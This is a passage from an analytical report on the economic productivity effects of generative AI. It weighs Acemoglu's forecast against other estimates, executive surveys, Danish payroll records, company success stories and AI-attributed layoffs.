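This is the gain over the whole decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. By the end of the decade, it amounts to roughly $200 billion of American output a year, about a quarter of what five hyperscalers were expected to invest in 2026 alone. The hyperscalers could still earn a return, because they also sell to other countries and because customers may pay AI companies with money that used to go to staff, which brings in revenue even if the economy gains little.

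Both numbers in the formula come from other people's research. In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, rated occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help people do in half the time. From their ratings, Acemoglu calculated that AI could affect tasks worth 19.9% of the economy. But companies won't automate a task if the system costs more than it saves. Maja Svanberg and colleagues had found that computer vision, which lets software interpret images, would pay for itself in about 23% of the work it could do, so Acemoglu multiplied 19.9% by 23% to get 4.6%.

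Acemoglu based the cost saving on the early experiments, averaging the 40% time saving from Noy and Zhang and the 14% output gain from customer support to get 27%. Converting the output gain into a time saving would change the average by only about one point. The saving applies only to labour, which he put at 53.5% of the cost of the affected tasks, so the overall cost saving is 27% × 53.5%, or 14.4%.

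Acemoglu thought even 0.66% was probably too high. The experiments had tested tasks that are easy to learn and judge, and he expected smaller savings on harder ones, such as diagnosing an unusual illness. He lowered his forecast to about 0.53% to allow for this.

### How other forecasters get ten times as much

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate disagreements about each one add up to a very large disagreement about the result. The alternative values below are only illustrations:

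| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Tasks affected | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| AI could affect 40% of tasks, not 19.9% | 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| Automation pays for 80% of those, not 23% | 15.9% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| AI saves 50% of labour, not 27% | 4.6% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| All three | 32% | 26.8% | 8.6% |

Goldman Sachs's economists forecast in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by about 9% over a decade. The biggest difference from Acemoglu's forecast is that they expected AI to automate 25% of all work tasks eventually, while he assumed 4.6%. Using 25% in his calculation raises his result to 3.6%. Goldman's economists also assumed larger savings and expected workers whose tasks disappeared to move to other productive work. Their forecast was for labour productivity, which also rises when companies buy more equipment.

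Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula but chose the inputs from a wider set of studies. Their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68, which is about what Acemoglu estimated for a full ten years.

The 23% looks like the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs. It comes from a study of vision systems that a company would have to develop for each job, such as checking ingredients in a bakery. A bakery that subscribes to a language model can use it for letters, accounts and recipes at almost no extra cost. AI has also become much cheaper since 2024, so automation should now be profitable for a larger share of tasks, though nobody has measured how large.

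More capable models have also made the 19.9% outdated, because the ratings behind it are from 2023, when AI mostly answered one question at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which uses data from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, estimates that the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This doesn't show how many of those tasks Codex completed, but a list of tasks that a 2023 chatbot could speed up clearly leaves out some that AI can speed up in 2026.

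It is harder to say what should replace the 27%. The early experiments used older models, which suggests a higher figure. But they also used short tasks that suited AI, and the 2025 trial showed that the saving on difficult work can be negative, so the figure could instead be lower.

Anthropic published a newer forecast in January 2026, also using Hulten's theorem. In late 2025, it had estimated from 100,000 conversations with its Claude models that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for a decade, but it lowered this to about one point after allowing for tasks that Claude fails to complete. The forecast covers far more kinds of work than Acemoglu's two experiments did. But Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, nobody timed the users, and Anthropic sells the product. Given how wrong experienced developers were about their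 own time savings, Claude's time estimates deserve less trust than measured results, even old ones.

### Why gains shrink on the way to total output

Speeding up one task raises output only if the rest of the work can keep up. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post on these forecasts, gives the example of a lawyer who drafts documents twice as fast but still has to wait for client meetings, reviews and court dates.

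The best evidence on this comes from the software industry. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers as they adopted three generations of AI tools, from automatic suggestions to agents that work alone. They compared each developer with a similar one from a year earlier. Developers who adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their number of commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, projects worked on by 50%, and finished releases by only 30%.

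Demirer and colleagues then looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. Developers were publishing more new apps, yet total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need more time to find them. This part of the study doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

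Economists measure how well one input can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution. A value of zero means that it can't do so at all, and high values mean that it can easily. Demirer and colleagues estimate a value of 0.25 between the work AI does and the human work that follows. Suppose writing and reviewing code are equally important, and the amount of reviewing stays the same. If AI multiplies the amount of code by *A*, output becomes:

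output = (0.5 × A^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. Twice as much code raises output by 21%, ten times as much raises it by just under 26%, and no amount can raise it by more than 26%. Hulten's formula gives a cost saving of 25% for twice as much code and 45% for ten times as much, because it assumes that people who finish writing early can help with reviewing or do something equally valuable. If they can't, better models bring smaller and smaller gains until AI can do the reviewing too.

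AI can also make code review slower. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms and found that reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, and that reviewers left more comments and sent more code back for changes. This extra work offset part of the time that AI saved the writer, and an experiment that timed only the writer would miss it.

Finally, workers may not use the time they save to produce more. *The real ROI of AI for knowledge work (what reaches the paycheck)* (Sumi, 2026) reports that in Danish workplaces that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied, chatbots saved 2.8% of working hours but had no significant effect on pay or recorded hours. Humlum told Fortune (2025) that where employers don't openly encourage AI, staff can hardly tell their boss that it has made them faster and ask for more work. They may take longer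 breaks instead, which benefits them but adds nothing to GDP.

### Why gains could grow

Hulten's formula, as Acemoglu used it, counts only cheaper ways of doing what people already do. AI may also let people do work that was beyond them. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) tested this with 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. They gave AI to some apprentices, chosen at random, and included tasks that the apprentices' training did not cover. On those tasks, AI raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points, and apprentices given AI understood their work no worse than those without it.

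A small firm might now give such an apprentice a job it could never have afforded to hire a specialist for. The whole value of that job is new output, which a calculation based on existing tasks leaves out. If the firm would otherwise have hired the specialist, the gain is only the difference in cost. The trial measured what the apprentices could do on set tasks, so it doesn't show how often employers would give them such work.

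Faster research could matter more than anything in the formula because it could raise productivity every year, while cheaper bookkeeping raises it only once. An extra half a percentage point of growth each year adds about 5% after ten years, more than seven times Acemoglu's total. The trial with social scientists is only a small test of this, since most economic growth doesn't come from social science. But it shows the same pattern as the software studies, in which AI increased the number of things people started more clearly than the number they finished.

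### What experiments can't capture

Most experiments are short. The Alibaba trial lasted 17 days, and *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a Harvard Business School trial that compares different kinds of agents in a large company, was due to last ten days. Over several months, people may get better at using AI, or they may stop checking its work carefully and make more mistakes. Companies need years to reorganise around a new technology, as factories did with electric motors, so trials this short cannot show the effects of that reorganisation.

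Researchers also have to choose tasks they can score. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest trials so far, randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company to no AI, weaker AI or stronger AI for a day of programming. The researchers removed every task that the strongest available model, working from the written instructions, could solve at the first attempt. This makes sense for a study of human skill, but it leaves out the work on which AI would save the most time. The trial could also make AI look better than it is, because the company took away employees' usual AI tools and the group without AI may do worse than people who had never relied on it. Bennett and colleagues had not posted results when they registered the trial in August.

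Studies measure productivity in different ways, which makes their results hard to combine. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used about five. In Demirer's data, the same developers appear 30% more productive if one counts releases and 180% more productive if one counts commits.

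By the time researchers publish a result, the model they tested is often obsolete. Alibaba's agent dates from May 2024 and was tested that August, but the paper didn't appear until May 2026. The company gave the agent to all its customer service workers the day after the trial ended, which left no comparison group. Acemoglu's forecast for the decade to 2034 rests on experiments with AI from 2023 or earlier. Newer models make those measured time savings a poor guide to what AI can do now, but they don't remove the need to review code, meet clients or find customers for a new app.

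## Surveys and firm records: reported and measured gains

Experiments show how AI affects a task over a few days or months. Researchers have asked managers and searched payroll records to find out whether companies produce more as a result. Most executives in central bank surveys report no effect on productivity so far, while companies that publicise their own AI projects describe finishing years of work in weeks.

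### What 6,000 executives reported

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the surveys, except in Australia, where Macquarie University did. Unlike a software company describing its customers' results, the executives had no AI product to promote.

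| Question | Period | No effect | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on productivity | Past three years | 89% | +0.29% |
| AI's effect on productivity | Next three years | 60% | +1.4% |
| AI's effect on employment | Past three years | over 90% | about zero |
| AI's effect on employment | Next three years | 63% | −0.7% |

Productivity here means sales per employee. At the time of the survey, 69% of the companies used some form of AI, most often to write text. The executives used it for about an hour and a half a week.

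Journalists have widely quoted the 89%. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026) rounds it to nine in ten senior managers who "see no measurable improvement". But the 89% includes companies that don't use AI. If every company that noticed an effect uses AI, then 11 of every 69 users noticed one, or about 16%, which is still a small minority.

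A company can also benefit from AI without its executives noticing any change in overall productivity. If a company with 1,000 employees makes its ten bookkeepers 20% faster, its productivity rises by about 0.2%. Its finance director would reasonably answer "no effect" in a survey, although the software may well have paid for itself.

The 1.4% forecast is less precise than it looks. Executives chose from five ranges, and the researchers counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%. The 12% of executives who chose that range therefore account for about 0.9 percentage points of the average. If those executives expected gains of 15%, the average would be about 2.3%.

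Yotzov and colleagues trust these forecasts partly because the same panels have predicted their own sales and staff numbers well a year ahead. But predicting next year's sales in a familiar business is much easier than predicting what a new technology will do over three years, and the British results give some reason for doubt. In early 2025 British executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.5% over three years, and by the following winter they expected 1.9%. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) reports newer results from the same survey, which the Bank of England published in November 2026. In those results, executives expected about 0.9 points a year, or 2.7% over three years.

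The gains executives reported for the previous three years rose more slowly than their expectations, from just under 0.3% to about 0.5%. At an even pace, the 1.9% forecast would have added roughly half a percentage point in the nine months or so between the surveys, more than twice the increase they reported. They may have expected most of the gain to come later.

### How many companies use AI

In November 2025, 78% of the American companies in Yotzov's survey used AI. At about the same time, the US Census Bureau put the share at only 18%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, explains part of the difference. Most American companies are very small, and small companies use AI less. Weighting companies by their number of employees raises the Census figure to 32%.

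The surveys also asked different questions. Yotzov and colleagues listed several technologies, including robotics and image processing, and counted a company as a user if it had any of them. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), also reports a survey of individuals, about 41% of whom used generative AI for work. Some of them probably use it without their employer knowing, so a manager answering for the company would miss them.

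Adoption has continued to grow, but slowly on the Census Bureau's measure. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of companies used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows that by August the share ranged from about a fifth of the smallest employers to more than a third of the largest. Comparing these figures with earlier ones overstates the growth because the survey question changed. The Federal Reserve note explains that the Census Bureau used to ask whether companies used AI to produce goods or services, and in November 2025 began asking about any business function.

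None of these figures measures how much a company uses AI. A shop with one chatbot subscription and a bank that has rebuilt its customer service around AI agents each count as one user.

### Two answers from the same finance chiefs

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, in the same winter. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much it had changed the company's revenue and its number of employees, and calculated a second figure:

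implied productivity gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

For example, if AI raised revenue by 1% and reduced staff by 0.5%, the implied gain is 1.5%. The two methods gave very different results:

| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain that executives reported | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Gain implied by their revenue and staffing answers | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The lower figure, which the paper's summary calls "measured", comes from executives' estimates of how much of the change in revenue and staffing was due to AI, not from company accounts. The higher figure is also based on executives' estimates, in this case of the change in output per worker.

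Baslandze and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a delay, in which AI makes staff more productive one year and the extra revenue arrives the next. They point out that the gain executives reported for 2025 matches the implied gain for 2026, both overall and in each of four broad industries.

That match is weak evidence, because the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives. People who always expect revenue to catch up next year would give the same answers. A survey after 2026 could separate the two explanations by asking executives about that year's results. If revenue lags by a year, their answers should imply a gain of about 1.8%. If they imply about 0.6% again, and executives now expect revenue to catch up in 2027, optimism is the better explanation.

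The survey's answer ranges could also produce a gap between reported and implied gains, even without any delay. The smallest increase executives could choose was 1 to 5%, which the researchers counted as 3%. Suppose AI raises a company's revenue by 0.8% and cuts its staff by 0.4%, so productivity rises by 1.2%. An accurate executive would report a productivity gain of 1 to 5% but "little to no change" in revenue and staff. The reported gain would be 3% and the implied gain zero. Baslandze and colleagues checked their results using the top and bottom of each range, but this doesn't solve the problem if small changes still count as zero.

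Falling prices are another possible explanation. If an accounting firm completes 3% more tax returns with the same staff but lowers its fees by 3%, its output per worker rises without increasing its revenue. The whole gain goes to its customers, so it won't appear in the firm's revenue the next year either.

A comparison with Yotzov's survey shows how much a question's wording can matter. American executives in that survey put AI's effect at less than 0.3% over three years, while the finance chiefs put it at 1.8% for 2025 alone. The samples differed, but both surveys covered a wide range of American companies within weeks of each other, so an estimate from either one needs a wide margin of error.

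Some of the extra revenue may also be sales taken from rivals. In a revised version of the paper, Baslandze and colleagues find that companies gained most when they used AI to improve products or reach customers, and that cost cutting mattered less. Adding up the executives' answers would give the right total for the economy only if executives whose companies lost those sales also attributed the losses to AI.

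### Danish pay and hours

Payroll records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on anyone's impression. Humlum and Vestergaard, whose estimate of time savings appeared earlier, surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots are likely to affect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they linked the answers of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official Danish employment records.

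They compared changes in pay rather than levels, because early adopters may already have earned more. If pay rises by 4% for both adopters and similar workers who don't use chatbots, the estimated effect is zero, even if adopters earned much more at the start.

The newest version of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), finds no effect on earnings or recorded hours and rules out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. Chatbots had saved these workers nearly 3% of their time on average, so the records would have shown a rise in earnings if employers had passed on the full saving as higher pay.

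The result also holds for workers who use chatbots intensively and for those who report large gains, according to a summary of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. It holds even in occupations with flexible pay, so rigid pay scales can't fully explain it. Workers who report large gains either overestimate how much more they produce or are not paid for it.

However, pay and hours do not measure output. An employer could keep the whole gain as profit, or pass it on to customers, without changing anyone's pay. The records are good evidence that chatbots did not quickly transform pay or working time in Denmark, but they cover a period before most companies had AI agents, so they provide little evidence about the effects of agents in 2026.

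Humlum and Vestergaard did find changes in the work itself. Employers added tasks such as checking AI output, and some adopters moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful, but too few moved to affect average earnings.

### The claim that 95% of AI projects fail

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) reported in *The GenAI Divide* that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. News outlets often turned this into a claim that 95% of corporate AI projects fail. The report came from NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that develops technology for AI agents.

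The report drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. None of these is a random sample of companies or of projects. The figures for tools that companies built or bought for a particular task show where the 95% comes from:

| Stage | Tools for a particular task | General chatbots |
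|---|---|---|
| Organisations that considered them | 60% | 80% |
| Organisations that ran a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| Organisations that put them into successful use | 5% | 40% |

The table doesn't support a 95% failure rate for projects, because the 5% is a share of all organisations, including the 40% that never considered such a tool. Among organisations that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded, compared with four in five for general chatbots.

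The report's definition of success was also strict but vague. A task-specific tool counted only if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit. Many useful projects would fail that test in their first few months, especially if nobody had recorded how long the work took before. By the report's own account, its figures came from interviews rather than company records and were only roughly accurate.

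The sample is also small. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations, it represents about three of them. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

*The GenAI Divide* is better evidence that many companies struggled to turn pilots into working systems in the first half of 2025. It also found that employees at most of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, often without official approval. Any time they saved would not count as a return on a corporate project. The report recommended agents that learn and remember, which are close to what NANDA develops, so NANDA's researchers had some interest in finding that existing tools fell short.

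### What company success stories can establish

Technology companies have published much more impressive results from their own work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the Rust programming language. One engineer supervised Anthropic's Claude, and moving the program's roughly 535,000 lines of code took 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the engineer who did most of GitHub's rebuild put the AI bill at about $120,000.

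These cases show that such projects are possible. A single working program is enough to show that AI can help with more than small pieces of code. The cases also show that large rewrites can now be cheap enough for companies to attempt.

These examples don't show how much the companies gained. GitHub's engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Suppose that means eight people for 18 months at $250,000 each a year, or $3 million. If GitHub would have paid for that, AI saved it most of the $3 million, after the AI bill and the cost of the staff who worked on the rewrite. But if GitHub would otherwise have kept the old software, the gain is only what the new version is worth to it, which could be much less. The companies also have an interest in reporting large gains, since GitHub sells Copilot and Anthropic owns Bun.

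AI is unusually well suited to rewriting existing software. The old program shows exactly what the new one must do, and engineers can test the two against each other, whereas someone designing a new product has no such reference.

Readers also cannot work out an average gain from published successes. If 50 companies announce spectacular rewrites, the number that tried might be 60 or 1,000. The announcements would look the same either way, because companies rarely publicise projects they abandon early.

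OpenAI's evidence is better in this respect because it includes failures. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

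A success rate of 46% doesn't mean researchers became 46% more productive. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour whether or not it succeeded. The agent saves an average of 0.46 × 3 − 0.5 hours, or about 53 minutes, per task. At March's success rate, it would have saved only 11 minutes. Doubling the success rate therefore raised the time saved almost fivefold, which is one way gains could grow quickly as agents improve.

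But OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give agents, and presumably pick ones that agents are likely to manage. They also know the tools better than almost anyone and use them on a scale few companies could afford. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The companies in Baslandze's survey of finance chiefs had much smaller budgets, and the typical small company expected to spend $12,500 on AI in all of 2026.

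### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a labour force of roughly 170 million people. Even if all the laid-off workers were still looking for a job, they would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate, which was 4.0% in November according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

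Some of the 208,000 layoffs probably had little to do with AI. A company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, which critics call AI washing. Attributing layoffs to AI can also be true but misleading. A company that dismisses 1,000 people to help pay for data centres has cut jobs because of AI, but AI is not doing their work.

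Other companies have reasons to leave AI out of the explanation. Blaming it may anger customers and politicians. Employees who think they will lose their jobs to AI also have little reason to help their employer use it well. And a manager may not know whether a smaller team copes because of new software or because sales are weak.

The largest omission is probably jobs that companies never fill. If 100 people leave a company of 1,000 in a year and it replaces only 50, it shrinks by 5% without laying anyone off. British companies that expected AI to reduce their staff told Yotzov and colleagues that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. If American companies had behaved the same way, 208,000 layoffs would have come with about 416,000 unfilled jobs. This is a rough illustration because it assumes that companies attributed the layoffs correctly.

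Baslandze and colleagues asked finance chiefs about the total change in employment, which includes unfilled jobs. The finance chiefs expected AI to reduce American employment by about 502,000 jobs in 2026, less than 0.4% of the workforce, with a plausible range of 262,000 to 741,000. Large companies expected to cut jobs and small ones to add a few.

Low unemployment is good evidence against mass job losses so far, but not against a smaller effect on hiring. American payrolls fell slightly in November, and people who can't find a first job may stay in education instead of looking for work. AI has also created jobs that offset some of the losses in the totals. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

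A job cut is also poor evidence of higher productivity unless the company maintains its output. If it dismisses 5% of its staff and its output falls by 5%, output per worker has not changed.

### Why reported gains exceed realised ones

Some gains are real even though they never appear in the company's accounts, while others exist only in a manager's answer to a survey. Suppose an accounting firm reports that AI has raised productivity by 10%, but its revenue per employee has risen by only 2%. The other eight points might have several causes:

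| What happened | Points | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Staff spent time correcting AI's mistakes, which nobody counted | 2 | Misperception |
| The manager who bought the software rounded the gain up | 2 | Incentives |
| Staff spent time learning new procedures | 1 | Timing |
| The firm cut its fees to keep up with its rivals | 2 | Gain to customers |
| Staff worked at an easier pace | 1 | Gain to workers |

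In this example, AI has already produced a gain of five points, including the benefits to customers and workers, and the new procedures may add more later. An investor who looked only at revenue would see a gain of two points, while a reader who accepted the manager's figure would see ten.

Misperception has the most direct evidence, since METR's developers felt faster when they were slower. Workers may also overestimate their gains because they forget the time they spent correcting AI output. CFO Brew's *CFOs optimism about the US economy rose in Q1* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Workday, in which employees spent more than a third of the time AI saved them on redoing work. That figure is also an employee estimate, so it may be wrong.

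Sellers of AI publish the largest gains, and executives in central bank surveys report the smallest. This pattern fits their incentives, but sellers also describe their best projects while the surveys cover ordinary companies, so the difference would exist even if everyone were honest.

It is plausible that the gains from AI will be delayed, since factories took a long time to benefit from electric motors, but the surveys don't yet show such a delay. The finance chiefs' answers are based on a forecast, and British executives' results have grown more slowly than they expected.

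Hours did not fall in the Danish records, so workers may have taken the gains as easier days. The records are equally consistent with gains smaller than workers believed. To distinguish between these explanations, and to detect gains that went to customers, researchers would need to measure the work itself, such as how many tax returns each employee completes, how many need correcting and what clients pay for them. Few companies publish such figures, and most surveys ask about sales instead.
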